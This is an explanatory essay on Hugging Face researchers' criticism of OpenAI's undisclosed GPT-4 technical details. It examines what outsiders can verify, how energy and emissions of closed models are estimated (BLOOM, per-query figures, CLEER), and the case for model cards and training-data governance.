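# Hugging Face researchers' objections to secrecy in frontier model reports

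## What the GPT-4 report withheld, and why critics said it could not be checked

GPT-4 is a large language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict the next word or fragment of a word. It uses this ability to answer questions, write code and sit exams. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released it on 14 March 2023 with the *GPT-4 Technical Report*. Developers publish technical reports with new models. These look like research papers, but journals do not usually review them. The GPT-4 report was 98 pages long, including a system card (a developer's account of a model's tested risks and safeguards). It gave many test scores but almost no information about how OpenAI had built the model.

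OpenAI had moved towards this secrecy in stages. With GPT-2, it published the technical details and the weights. Weights, also called parameters, are the learned numbers that determine how a model responds. With GPT-3, it published the details but withheld the weights, which made GPT-3 a closed model, meaning outsiders can use it only through the developer's service. With GPT-4, it withheld both.

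Critics objected within a day. The critics, then or later, included four people at Hugging Face, a New York company that hosts openly shared models and datasets. They objected that nobody outside OpenAI could check the results, and that OpenAI had not disclosed the energy use and carbon emissions or documented the model and its training data. They also argued that open science, which means publishing enough data, code, methods and results for others to check and extend the work, was a workable alternative.

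### The four critics and their employer

Sasha Luccioni was a research scientist at Hugging Face in 2023 and later its AI and climate lead. She had left by 13 May 2026, when she and Boris Gamazaychikov, formerly of Salesforce, launched the Sustainable AI Group, a research and advisory firm in Montréal, according to BetaKit's *Ex-Hugging Face, Salesforce leaders partner on AI sustainability venture*.

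Margaret Mitchell was Hugging Face's Chief Ethics Scientist in 2023 and had earlier founded and co-led Google's Ethical AI group, according to *Margaret Mitchell*, a speaker biography from MIT Technology Review. The organisers of a 2026 conference on recommender systems gave her the same title when they listed her keynote, *Curating Minds*. Yacine Jernite coordinated data work for BigScience, the project that built the open model BLOOM. He is Head of Machine Learning and Society at Hugging Face, according to the ACLU's *News & Commentary written by Yacine Jernite*.

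Clem Delangue co-founded Hugging Face and ran it in 2023. He was still its chief executive in November 2026, when the chip maker Nvidia was due to buy the company for $12.93 billion, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Hugging Face défend l’IA open source après le départ de Jensen Huang* (2026).

These four made most of their comments about GPT-4 as individuals. Hugging Face states its own positions in the papers it sends to policymakers, but it describes that policy work as rooted in its researchers' expertise, so the same people may well have contributed to those papers. Delangue, as chief executive, comes closest to speaking for the company.

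All four also worked for a business that depends on people sharing models. William Falcon, chief executive of the software company Lightning AI and a sharp critic of the report, told VentureBeat that many of the people complaining were OpenAI's competitors, annoyed that they could not copy the results. This commercial interest is a reason to examine the arguments closely, but it does not answer them.

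### What OpenAI left out

OpenAI listed the omissions in one sentence near the start of the report. Each omitted detail would have been useful to outsiders.

| Withheld | What an outsider could do with it |
|---|---|
| Architecture (how the network's parts connect, and whether all of it or only some of it works on each word) | Build a network of the same kind, and test whether the design explains a gain in performance |
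| Model size (the number of parameters) | Compare the model fairly with others, and estimate what it costs to run |
| Hardware (the type and number of chips) | Judge who could afford to repeat the work, and estimate its electricity use |
| Training compute (the total calculation that went into building the model) | Tell a better method from a bigger budget |
| Dataset construction | Look for test questions, biases and copyrighted text in the training data |
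| Training method | Try the same procedure on a smaller model and see whether it has the claimed effect |

OpenAI disclosed only generic details about how it built GPT-4. The model was a Transformer, the standard design for language models. OpenAI trained it on public and licensed data, then adjusted it by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and further training pushes it towards the kind they prefer.

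The GPT-4 report describes how OpenAI forecast the model's final loss, a measure of its error in predicting text, by fitting the curve $L(C) = aC^b + c$ to much smaller models. Here $C$ is training compute, $a$ and $b$ set how fast the error falls as compute grows, and $c$ is the error that no amount of compute removes. The report's graph shows that the forecast was very close. But OpenAI rescaled the compute axis to put GPT-4 at 1 and gave no values for the constants, so readers cannot repeat the calculation.

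Outsiders tried to guess the missing details. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023), from the same month, started from that graph. If GPT-4 were an ordinary network following the published scaling laws, a model of its size would have needed about 28 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training text, twenty times the largest dataset anyone had reported. If it were instead a "mixture of experts", in which only part of the network works on each token, it would have needed about 2 trillion tokens and had about 1.1 trillion parameters. The two token estimates differ fourteenfold because they assume different architectures, and OpenAI had withheld GPT-4's architecture.

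### OpenAI's reasons

OpenAI's report gave two reasons for withholding details: the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large models. OpenAI also acknowledged "the scientific value of further transparency" and planned to share more details with selected third parties, who would advise it on weighing that value against its competitive and safety concerns.

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, explained the reasons in interviews, the longest of which is Vincent's *OpenAI co-founder on company’s past approach to openly sharing research*, for The Verge. Sutskever said that GPT-4 had taken nearly the whole company a very long time to produce, and that many other firms wanted to do the same thing. Safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", but he said it would become so, because it would eventually be quite easy to do a great deal of harm with such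 models. He said of OpenAI's earlier openness, "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong." He argued that giving away artificial general intelligence made no sense if it was going to be as potent as OpenAI believed, and he expected this to be obvious to everyone within a few years.

Sutskever also told Fortune that the secrecy was mainly because "it is simply a competitive environment", and that safety was a reason to limit information about more capable models in future (Kahn, 2023, *With GPT-4, OpenAI’s chief scientist says the company has ‘a recipe ...’*). When Vincent asked whether OpenAI was withholding details of its training data for fear of copyright suits, Sutskever answered that "training data is technology" and that OpenAI withheld it for much the same reason as the parameter count. He did not reply when asked whether the data was free of pirated material. He saw "merit" in the argument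 that outside study of models helps people develop safeguards, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access to its systems for that reason.

The expected consensus had not formed by early 2025, even inside OpenAI. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "on the wrong side of history" about openness (Fortune, *Sam Altman says OpenAI is ‘on the wrong side of history’*, 2025). But OpenAI's documentation did not get fuller. *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026) traces it from GPT-3's long research paper, through GPT-4's partial report, to scattered system cards, launch posts and web pages for the GPT-5 series. Whether competition and safety justify the secrecy depends partly on what open projects have achieved.

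### Luccioni's objection

Luccioni told Motherboard, Vice's technology section, that the report and system card had left her with more questions than answers, and that as a scientist she found it hard to rely on results "that I can't verify or replicate". The article, *OpenAI’s GPT-4 Is Closed Source and Shrouded in Secrecy*, also includes a protest that OpenAI had hidden the labour of human annotators and the emissions from training. Speaking to the journal Nature the same month, she called closed models, which only the companies that own them can build on, "dead-ends in science".

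Falcon objected that OpenAI had presented a product announcement as research. He told VentureBeat that an academic paper that reports a benchmark score also gives readers a way to validate it, and that OpenAI had offered none. He did not object to a company keeping its methods secret and boasting about its product.

Luccioni's phrase joins two acts, verifying and replicating, that call for different information. Her objection is much stronger for some purposes than for others.

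### Rebuilding the model

Strictly replicating GPT-4 would require another team to train a second model by the same method and see whether it behaved similarly. Luccioni was right that the report makes this impossible. OpenAI would probably agree, since Sutskever told Kahn that the company did not want rivals to replicate its achievement quickly.

How much this secrecy hurt science is harder to judge. Altman put the cost of training GPT-4 at more than 100 million dollars, so very few laboratories could have repeated the work even with full instructions. Falcon conceded something similar about Google's papers, which he compared to a restaurant recipe that perhaps four people in the world could cook. But researchers seldom need to repeat all of the work, since they can try a single technique on a small model. Falcon's example was RLHF, which was already public when ChatGPT came out, so other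 companies, including Anthropic, could reproduce many of OpenAI's results. He suspected that GPT-4 used a modified RLHF, or perhaps just different data, but he could not tell which.

Calling closed models "dead-ends" still overstates the problem. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) criticizes closed models severely but accepts them as existence proofs, because a high score shows that some system can do the task at that level. Researchers working on open models can then use the score as a target. They can't study why the closed model works, but they can keep working on the same problem. Falcon observed in 2023 that open imitations of OpenAI's products were arriving faster each time.

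### Checking claims about the model

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored around the top 10% of test takers on a simulated bar exam. Testing such a claim seems to require only access to the model and a copy of the exam, and OpenAI released Evals, its software for running such tests. Outsiders did test the model, and some of their findings were unflattering. In 2023 researchers tested GPT-4 on a set of abstract puzzles called ConceptARC, without needing its parameter count. It scored below 33% in every category, while people scored at least 91%.

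Outside researchers could not check whether the bar exam's questions were in GPT-4's training data. A model that has been trained on the answers may score well without being able to handle new questions. OpenAI ran its own checks and found that a minority of the exam problems had been in the training data. It rescored each exam without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, had accidentally been included in the training data, and it dropped those results. OpenAI was candid about this, but only someone with access to the training data could have found the error. Outsiders can test the model on new questions, but they have to take the published scores on trust.

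Michaelov and colleagues add three problems that arise even when a tester has access to the service.

- The model may change without notice. On a test of recognising prime numbers, the scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 shifted by as much as 60% from the versions of March 2023 to those of June. OpenAI has not always announced its updates to ChatGPT, so two teams testing "the same" model may be testing different ones.
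- The model comes wrapped in other software. A hidden prompt, filters, web search and an undisclosed method of choosing words all shape the answer, and a tester cannot tell which of them produced a given behaviour.
- The service returns text, while many tests need the probabilities behind it. One such test asks whether a model gives a higher probability to a camper stuffing an old sweater with leaves, for a pillow, than to her filling it with water. The model's single favourite answer does not settle that.

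They conclude that closed models can support evaluation and comparison "only in principle" and cannot support research on a model's internal workings at all.

Much of this complaint is about the terms of access, which a fuller report in March 2023 would not have resolved. OpenAI could have disclosed GPT-4's size and still updated the model. Michaelov and colleagues propose that providers let users name an exact version, keep old versions available and give assurances that they are doing so. A company could do all that and still keep its architecture secret, though Michaelov and colleagues knew of none that did. Open weights, meaning learned parameters that anyone can download, solve the problem more thoroughly because a researcher can keep a copy. Ruling out contamination, however, requires someone other than the developer to see the training data.

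OpenAI removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT in 2025 and from its API, through which other programs call the model, on 23 October 2026. Outsiders can therefore no longer check the scores in the 2023 report by testing the model themselves, which had been one reply to the critics.

### Checking what the model produces

A mathematical proof written for Lean, a program that checks each step mechanically, is valid or invalid regardless of who wrote it. Michaelov and colleagues count verifiable solutions of this sort among the legitimate scientific uses of closed models. Other mathematicians can verify such a proof and build on it without knowing how the developer made the system that wrote it, so "dead-end" is the wrong word for results of this kind.

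Lean can verify the theorem, but not how the system discovered it. Outsiders have to rely on the developer's word for how many attempts the system needed, how much computing it used and whether people steered it.

Most of what people ask these systems to do is also unlike a proof. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of medical diagnosis, where a doctor would want to know how confident the model is in its first suggestion. The usual ways of estimating confidence rely on the model's probabilities, which a fully closed service does not release. The doctor can ask the model to state its confidence, but the number it gives may not match the probabilities it computed.

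## Whether the energy use and emissions of an undisclosed model can be known

Nobody can tell from a model's answers how much electricity was used to produce them or to train the model. OpenAI published no energy figures for GPT-4, nor the hardware and compute details that would have let outsiders make a rough estimate.

Luccioni, who has complained about this for years, described a "race to secrecy" since the launch of ChatGPT in Business Insider's *Sasha Luccioni tracks data about AI's impact on the environment* (2024). Her own words mostly support the complaint that outsiders cannot measure a closed model's energy use, rather than the broader one that they cannot estimate it. In Hugging Face's *What kind of environmental impacts are AI companies disclosing?* (2025), she and Theo Alves da Costa wrote that a figure from OpenAI "can give us an order of magnitude" but is "impossible to compare"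 with figures for other models. According to Desmond's *Getting a Read on the Carbon Footprint of AI Development*, she had also tried to estimate ChatGPT's carbon footprint from limited data.

Luccioni came closest to the broader claim in *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, June 2025), which defined an undisclosed model partly as one for which outside estimates "were not possible". Fifteen months later, her company published estimates for such models.

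Outside estimates now agree fairly well on how much electricity a typical chatbot answer uses, but estimates of the emissions from training a model such as GPT-4 are much less certain.

### The arithmetic, worked for BLOOM

The basic formula is short:

$$\text{emissions} = \text{energy} \times \text{carbon intensity}$$

Carbon intensity is the greenhouse gas emitted per unit of electricity, usually in kilograms of CO2 equivalent per kilowatt-hour (kWh). BLOOM, which the BigScience project trained on a public supercomputer in France, makes a good worked example because outsiders can look up both numbers. Luccioni, Viguier and Ligozat (2023), in *Estimating the Carbon Footprint of BLOOM, a 176B Parameter Language Model*, counted 1.08 million GPU-hours, a GPU-hour being one chip running for one hour. Each chip had a rated power of 400 watts, which gives 433,196 kWh, or 433 megawatt-hours (MWh).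 The French grid emitted about 0.057 kg per kWh:

$$433{,}196 \text{ kWh} \times 0.057 \text{ kg/kWh} \approx 24{,}700 \text{ kg} = 24.7 \text{ tonnes}$$

*LLaMA* (2023), Meta's paper on its own language models, uses the US average carbon intensity of 0.385 kg per kWh to compare models as if all had been trained in the same place. At that intensity, BLOOM's training run would have emitted about 167 tonnes. Someone who knew everything about the run except its location could therefore misestimate its emissions by a factor of nearly seven.

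Even with the location settled, published totals for BLOOM differ widely, mainly because they count different things.

| Tonnes of CO2 equivalent | What the figure counts |
|---|---|
| 24.7 | Electricity for the chips during the final training run |
| 30 | The same electricity, plus 20% for cooling and other data-centre overhead |
| 50.5 | Electricity for the chips (24.7), idle power (14.6) and manufacturing (11.2) |
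| 81 | The same three items, with idle power at 45 |
| 124 | The 50.5 tonnes, plus the project's other models and experiments |

The figures of 24.7, 50.5 and 124 tonnes are all from Luccioni and colleagues. The 81 tonnes is from *BLOOM* (2022), the paper that introduced the model. Almost all of the difference between 81 and 50.5 tonnes comes from the estimate of idle power. The 30 tonnes is from a table in *Misinformation by Omission*, which lists BLOOM at 520 MWh because it includes the overhead.

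The 50.5 tonnes is a partial life-cycle figure that leaves out disposal of the hardware and the model's later use. It includes embodied emissions, which come from making the hardware and are spread over its working life. Luccioni's team assumed that the machines would last six years and be in use 85% of the time. Nvidia did not publish the footprint of its chips, so the team used an outside source's lower bound of 150 kg per chip.

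To estimate idle power, the team measured the computer cluster's power draw in three states. With the servers off, the network, storage and cooling drew 27 kilowatts. Switching the servers on added 64 kilowatts, and training BLOOM added another 109, for a total of 200. At that average, the cluster would have used about 568 MWh over the 118 days and emitted about 32 tonnes. The published figures for chips and idle power add up to 39 tonnes, probably because the team calculated the chips' electricity use from their rated maximum power. Even insiders working on an open model can therefore be unsure of its electricity use by about a fifth.

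### How rare disclosure is

*Misinformation by Omission* also measured how often developers release such information, using 754 notable models from 2010 to the first quarter of 2025 in a database kept by the research group Epoch AI. Luccioni's team counted direct disclosure, where the developer reports energy or emissions, separately from indirect disclosure, where it releases compute data or weights that others can use to estimate them.

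No developer directly disclosed a model's energy use or emissions before 2019. The share of models with direct disclosure peaked at 10% in 2022 and then fell sharply, and by early 2025 most new notable models had neither direct nor indirect disclosure. The researchers suggest that ChatGPT's commercial success may have triggered the reversal. But even at its peak, direct disclosure was uncommon, so OpenAI was abandoning a recent practice that had never become the norm.

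The team then measured model use with data from OpenRouter, a service that sends developers' requests to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the tokens went through models with no disclosure, 14% through those with indirect disclosure and 2% through those with direct disclosure. Of the twenty most used models, only Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had direct disclosure.

OpenRouter's figures cover only the traffic that passes through it, so they leave out everyone who uses ChatGPT's own website or app and companies that buy directly from OpenAI. They also leave out people who run open models on their own machines, but that group is probably much smaller, so the true share of use without disclosure may well be above 84%.

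### The three watt-hours

The best-known figure for AI energy use is 3 watt-hours (Wh) per ChatGPT request, ten times as much as a Google search. Three watt-hours would run a 10-watt bulb for 18 minutes.

Luccioni's team traced the 3 Wh figure to John Hennessy, chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet, who told Reuters in 2023 that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Google had written in 2009 that a search used 0.3 Wh, and in an October 2023 article Alex de Vries multiplied the two numbers to get 3 Wh. Hennessy had no connection with OpenAI, and the search figure dated from a time when search engines worked quite differently.

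According to Epoch AI, de Vries instead relied on a calculation by the firm SemiAnalysis, which assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output for every query. That output is about 1,500 words, far more than most people get in an answer.

The 3 Wh estimate spread without its caveats, whichever account of its origin is right. Luccioni's team read 100 news articles that Google News returned in April 2025 for "ChatGPT energy consumption". Of these, 53 repeated the estimate or the comparison with a search, and 75 gave some energy estimate without mentioning uncertainty or citing a source. Only 5 called for transparency or caution.

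This is good evidence that secrecy misleads the public, and here it probably made OpenAI look worse than it was. But journalists who drop caveats share the blame, and a better estimate was possible without new disclosure from OpenAI.

### Better estimates of a single query

Epoch AI produced one in early 2025 for GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT:

1. It assumed that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, with two calculations per parameter, and that a typical answer has 500 tokens. That makes $500 \times 2 \times 10^{11} = 10^{14}$ calculations.
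2. An Nvidia H100 chip can do about $10^{15}$ calculations a second at best. Epoch AI assumed that it achieves a tenth of that in practice, so the answer takes about one second of chip time.
3. With its share of the server and the building, a chip draws up to 1,500 watts, and perhaps 70% of that on average. One second at 1,050 watts is about 0.3 Wh.

OpenAI had confirmed none of the key inputs to the estimate. Under other plausible assumptions, the estimate for a query ranges from about 0.1 to 4 Wh, and Epoch AI estimated that a query with a very long document attached uses almost 40 Wh.

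Four months later, Sam Altman wrote that the average ChatGPT query used about 0.34 Wh. In August 2025, Google's *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* put the median text prompt in the Gemini app at 0.24 Wh. Microsoft researchers later estimated a median of 0.31 Wh for large, well-run systems in *Energy use of AI inference, efficiency pathways, and test-time scaling*, with the middle half of their estimates between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh.

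The agreement is impressive, particularly since Epoch AI published before either company. I would be hard to explain if outside estimates were worthless.

Google's and OpenAI's figures are still not comparable. Google's 0.24 Wh consists of 0.14 for the AI chips, 0.06 for ordinary processors and memory, 0.02 for machines kept idle in reserve and 0.02 for the building. By a narrower method that Google says resembles earlier studies, the same prompt uses 0.10 Wh. The choice of method changes the result by a factor of 2.4, which is more than the gap between Google and OpenAI. Google also reports a median, while Altman reports an average, which a few very long queries can raise a great deal.

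Luccioni and Alves da Costa made several of these points in the Hugging Face post, where they graded the disclosures and admitted that the grades were subjective. They gave OpenAI a D because Altman had not said which model he meant or what an average query was. They gave Google a B-minus for describing its method well, but called its energy numbers "impossible to validate" because outsiders have no tool for measuring the power use of Google's own chips.

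The French company Mistral got a B for a peer-reviewed life-cycle study. The study reported 1.14 grams of CO2 equivalent for a 400-token answer, 38 times Google's figure for a median prompt. Mistral did not report the energy used, so nobody can tell how much of that gap comes from the model and how much from the electricity supply or the accounting. Google, for instance, subtracts for its renewable energy purchases when it calculates its emissions figure.

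Their other objection was that a per-query figure is not very informative without the number of queries. At 2.5 billion prompts a day, an outside estimate of ChatGPT's traffic, Altman's 0.34 Wh per query comes to about 310 million kWh a year. The objection seems right to me for climate accounting, but it supports publishing totals and does not count against the per-query estimates.

### Training GPT-4

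The 2023 protest in Vice concerned the emissions from training, which per-query figures leave out. Morand, Névéol and Ligozat estimated these emissions for GPT-4 and many other models in *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025). For GPT-4, they took a figure of 57 million GPU-hours from Epoch AI's database, added 20% for data-centre overhead and assumed the average US electricity mix because the model's developers are American. They estimated 32.8 million kWh and about 15,000 tonnes of CO2 equivalent, including 3,300 tonnes from manufacturing the hardware.

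Morand's team tested its method against published figures, and BLOOM was one of the worst mismatches. The method estimated emissions of 220 tonnes, while the published figures were 50 to 80. The team attributed the error to its assumptions about where BLOOM was trained and what electricity was used. Anyone can spot that mistake because BigScience named the supercomputer it used to train BLOOM.

There is no such check for GPT-4. Without hardware manufacturing, the team's estimate of 15,000 tonnes falls to about 12,200, which is within an earlier estimate of 12,000 to 15,000 that also excludes manufacturing. But the earlier estimate is also an outsider's calculation, and the two may agree because they share assumptions. Emissions also depend on the electricity source. The same 32.8 million kWh would emit about 1,900 tonnes on BLOOM's French grid and 21,000 on gas power at 0.64 kg per kWh.

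Morand's team lists what a developer would have to publish for a sound estimate, including the type and number of chips, how heavily they were used, the length of training and the location. OpenAI would have a reasonable objection to publishing most of these details, since a competitor could use them to calculate the training compute. Location and total emissions reveal much less. *Misinformation by Omission* draws a comparison with food labels, which list ingredients even though the industry is competitive.

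### Measuring closed models without opening them

A company can also let someone else measure its model in private. The AI Energy Score, a project that Luccioni and Gamazaychikov helped lead, gives models one to five stars for the energy their chips use on a standard task. It started with 166 models and 10 tasks and offered developers of closed models a secured testing environment, according to Sustainable Brands' *New AI Energy Score Helps Users Rein in Its Negative Impacts*.

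Developers of closed models were reluctant to take part. Hugging Face's *AI Models Hiding Their Energy Footprint?* said that this left the ratings without many of the most widely used models, "making objective comparisons impossible". The offer of a star rating weakens the competitive excuse for secrecy about energy, because a rating reveals very little about how a model works.

### CLEER

On 29 September 2026 Luccioni and Gamazaychikov's Sustainable AI Group released a method for estimating what closed developers would not let it measure. CLEER stands for Closed-model Latent Energy Estimation Range, and it works as follows:

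1. The group measures the energy use of open models on known hardware, under conditions like those of a commercial service. It tested more than 20 models, of 20 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, in over 2,400 runs and 425 million tokens.
2. It matches each closed model to the open models that most resemble it in observed performance.
3. It projects the closed model's energy use from the power curves measured for those open models, and adjusts the estimates to fit the few figures that companies have published.

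Estimated energy for the same task varied by a factor of more than 30 between models. On average, the largest models used nearly four times as much as the light ones. The cheaper model had the higher estimated energy in about one comparison in five, so price was an imperfect guide. A typical session with an agent, which carries out a task in many steps, used 27 times as much energy as a typical chat. Because people now use agents for much of their work, the 0.3 Wh figure is badly outdated.

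Matching models by performance is the weak point, because a provider can make a model respond faster with better chips or software. Two models with similar performance may therefore draw quite different amounts of power. According to the Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*, the comparisons also assume the same number of tokens for every model, so they understate the energy use of a model that writes long answers.

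The group estimates Gemini's energy use separately because the model runs on Google's own chips, which the group cannot measure. It starts from Google's published energy figure and adjusts it for Gemini's observed performance, including speed, the chips' known power characteristics, and assumptions about how Google runs them. It then gets a range by repeating the calculation with many random values for the uncertain inputs. The Gemini estimates therefore depend on a disclosure that Luccioni had, a year earlier, called impossible to validate.

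The carbon figures are less certain than the energy figures. The dashboard's default is gas power at 640 grams per kWh, about eleven times the carbon intensity of BLOOM's grid. Users can change that number, but they seldom know the correct value for a closed service.

With CLEER, Luccioni's firm has conceded that outsiders can make useful estimates for closed models, but it maintains that they cannot take measurements. It calls CLEER "an estimate until there's something better". Gamazaychikov said in Heatmap News' *Which AI Models Use the Most Energy?* (2026) that he hoped any provider who thought the results were wrong would "prove it with some actual data". Heatmap reported that no AI company had yet published a comparison of its own models' energy use.

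CLEER covers only inference, the computation that answers each request, so the 2023 complaint about GPT-4's training remains unresolved. OpenAI could settle it by publishing how much electricity the training used and the carbon intensity of the grid that supplied it.

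## The case for documenting models and governing training data

A developer could answer most of Luccioni's complaint about energy with a few numbers, but Mitchell and Jernite ask for fuller documentation. Mitchell wants developers to state what each model is for and how well it works for different groups of people. Jernite wants them to disclose where their training data came from and give the people behind it some say over its use.

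### What a model card contains

Mitchell made her best-known proposal while at Google. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) recommended in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* that every released model come with a model card, a one- to two-page document. It has nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that may affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats.

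In *Oversight of AI*, her written testimony to a US Senate subcommittee, Mitchell (2024) recalled that promotions and pay rises at Google pushed people to launch things. Model cards fit this incentive because they were ethical work that a team could launch.

The results section reports performance by group. One sample card covers a program that detects smiles in photographs. Among the faces the program labelled as smiling, the share that were not smiling was much higher for older men than for other groups, a difference that a single accuracy score would have hidden.

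Mitchell's team also wanted results for combinations of groups, and used a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors to explain why. The judges reasoned that the company could not have discriminated against Black women because it hired many women and many Black people. But it hired only white women as secretaries and only Black men for the factory, so Black women had no chance of a job. Separate figures for sex and race would not have shown this.

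The other sample card covers a classifier that scores online comments for toxicity. It recommends using the classifier to help human moderators and warns against fully automated moderation. In the card's results, the first version performed badly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", so a website that let it delete comments without human review could have silenced people it was supposed to protect. The fifth version performed much more evenly across groups.

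This standard allows for trade secrets, and a company could write a good model card while withholding most of what OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. The toxicity card describes its training data only in outline and calls it proprietary. The smile card gives the architecture as "Convolutional Neural Net", which is no more detailed than OpenAI's description of GPT-4 as a Transformer. Mitchell's team did, however, ask developers with proprietary data to publish basic details of the groups represented in it, and OpenAI published none for GPT-4.

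Model cards work less well for chatbots than for smile detectors. *EvalCards* (2025) points out that the original guidance predates today's general-purpose models and has no dedicated structure for safety tests. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes a format that links reported scores to records of the test runs behind them. Intended use is also harder to state for a program that people can ask to do almost anything. Mitchell told the Senate that "general purpose" is a myth, and that developers who use the phrase are not specifying the tasks. She is partly right, since developers can list the tasks and groups they have tested, but they can't foresee every use.

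### Why they want to see the training data

Mitchell's testimony emphasizes data more than the model card did. In 2015 she gave an early system a series of photographs of an oil-depot explosion that had wounded dozens of people. The system commented on how great the scene was, because its training data leaned towards positive sentiment. She argued that developers could predict many such failures before release by measuring their data.

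Mitchell gave an example from Google, which had written that its PaLM model "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" and could still translate between them. She doubted that the model had never seen such sentences, because developers seldom know their data that well.

ROOTS, the text and code that BigScience assembled to train BLOOM, suggests she was right to be wary. Its builders listed 46 human languages. Piktus, Akiki and colleagues searched the collection and also found Danish and Ukrainian, which are not on the list (*The ROOTS Search Tool*, 2023).

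Mitchell also warned that a company can claim to be open about "training data" when it means only the fine-tuning data, the smaller set used to adapt a model to a task. The pre-training data, which makes up most of the total, may remain secret.

Her November 2023 statement to the Senate's Insight Forum on high-impact AI discussed how regulation might apply to five groups: people who create data or appear in it, developers, companies that deploy AI, users, and everyone else AI affects. Documentation written only for users leaves out several of these groups.

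Jernite ties disclosure to specific rights. In Hugging Face's *Training Data Transparency in AI* (2023), he noted that EU privacy law lets people ask developers to delete their personal data, but they first need to know that a developer has it. EU copyright law lets authors opt out of text and data mining, but they can't see whether developers respect the opt-out.

He proposed a minimum standard for documenting training data in Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1*, his remarks to a panel of the US National AI Advisory Committee. It would require developers to list every dataset they used, with its size and purpose, and every source, with the conditions under which they obtained the data. He called this necessary but not sufficient for accountability.

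### What people can do with a searchable corpus

Piktus's team, which included Jernite and Luccioni, built a search engine over all 1.6 terabytes of ROOTS. It has several uses that no outsider had for GPT-4's data:

- **Finding personal data or one's own work.** People can search for their name, their email address or a passage they wrote, and flag a result that infringes their privacy or copyright.
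- **Checking for test questions.** One user found that ROOTS contained material from XNLI, a test of whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another in many languages. BLOOM's scores on XNLI are therefore unreliable.
- **Tracing bias.** The team asked BLOOM to continue the phrase "Two Muslims walked into" ten times, and four of the answers mentioned guns or death. In ROOTS, many of the web-crawl passages about "two Muslims" mentioned violence or terrorism, while passages from Wikipedia and academic papers were more varied.

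Ten answers are too few to measure BLOOM's bias, but the search points to a likely source that a developer could fix.

The same team showed that training data is a limited guide to a model's behaviour. BLOOM could complete Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, which appeared at least 47 times in ROOTS, but not a line from *Macbeth* that appeared at least seven times. It also generated a claim that the Golden Gate Bridge had gone from San Francisco to Cairo, though the team found no mention in the data of anything making that journey. This weakens Mitchell's case for prediction, since people who know what a model had the chance to learn still have to test what it learned.

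### Governing data instead of just publishing it

Data governance means rules on who may collect, hold, use and withdraw data, and who decides. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, started from a practical problem with deletion. If anyone can download a dataset, removing a document from the original does nothing about the copies. They proposed the following arrangement:

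1. A provider, such as a newspaper or an archive, gives text to a host and sets conditions on its use.
2. The host lets model developers use the text under a licence that passes on those conditions and forbids them to redistribute it.
3. When someone makes a valid request for removal, the host deletes the text. Developers may have to fetch a fresh version after a fixed period, so that old copies do not stay in use.

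A separate stewardship organisation would bring the parties together and offer standard licences to those without lawyers.

Letting people withdraw documents from training data makes it harder to meet Luccioni's demand for results that she can replicate, because repeating an experiment requires exactly the same data. Jernite's team, which included Luccioni and Mitchell, acknowledged this tension. A developer that discloses nothing undermines both open science and data governance, but the two goals conflict over how freely data should circulate.

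BigScience put part of the scheme into practice. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier et al., 2023) reports that 62% of the corpus came from sources that participants had chosen and documented, many of them at events with local language communities. The other 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made collection of web pages. The team added OSCAR to keep BLOOM comparable with other models and because the chosen sources supplied about a third less data than suited its computing budget.

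| Part of ROOTS | What BigScience and Hugging Face did with it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sources and processing steps | Published them, along with the software | So that others could inspect and reuse the work |
| The full text, in search results | Showed snippets of up to 128 words | So that people could look things up but not rebuild the corpus |
| A large subset of the datasets | Released it to people who accepted an ethical charter | To support research while keeping some control over use |
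| The complete corpus | Restricted it to researchers who applied for access | To respect the differing terms and rights attached to the sources |
| Personal details that the software could detect | Masked them in search results | To protect privacy |

The documentation recorded some of the project's failings. A software bug had limited the code from GitHub to files under one family of licences. The tools for removing personal data looked for patterns such as phone numbers and email addresses, and Laurençon and colleagues admitted that these tools were far from exhaustive. They also wrote that it was nearly impossible to identify the individual contributors to a web crawl and ask for their consent.

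A more serious weakness was that the governance structure operated only while the project lasted. People who found their data in ROOTS in 2023 could flag it, but Piktus and colleagues intended the flags mainly for research and said only that future projects might use them to honour removal requests. Deleting data from ROOTS would not have changed BLOOM, because nobody had a reliable way to remove a particular item from a trained model.

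The Stack, a later dataset of computer code from the BigCode project, handled removal better. Programmers can check whether it contains their code and opt out of future versions, using a tool listed in the Allen Institute for AI's *9 Data Governance Resources for Foundation Models*. Users of the dataset must keep their copies up to date.

### Developers' reasons for withholding data

ROOTS answers the privacy objection fairly well. A developer can describe a corpus and let people search it without releasing everything in it.

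Copyright is a harder problem. Meta documented the data for its first Llama model, and plaintiffs in a copyright lawsuit then cited its use of Books3, a collection of books. For Llama 2, Meta cut the description of the data to a paragraph, plus a page of safety and bias analysis. Anthropic settled another copyright case for $1.5 billion in 2025. Openness also attracts scrutiny that secretive companies avoid. The Washington Post could not examine ChatGPT's training data, so it analysed Google's open C4 dataset instead.

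Developers have good reason to fear disclosure, but their fear gives the public little reason to accept secrecy. Authors want the information because it could help them sue, which is also why companies want to hide it. A disclosure rule that binds every developer is a better way to deal with the unequal risk, because the most open developer would no longer be the easiest to sue.

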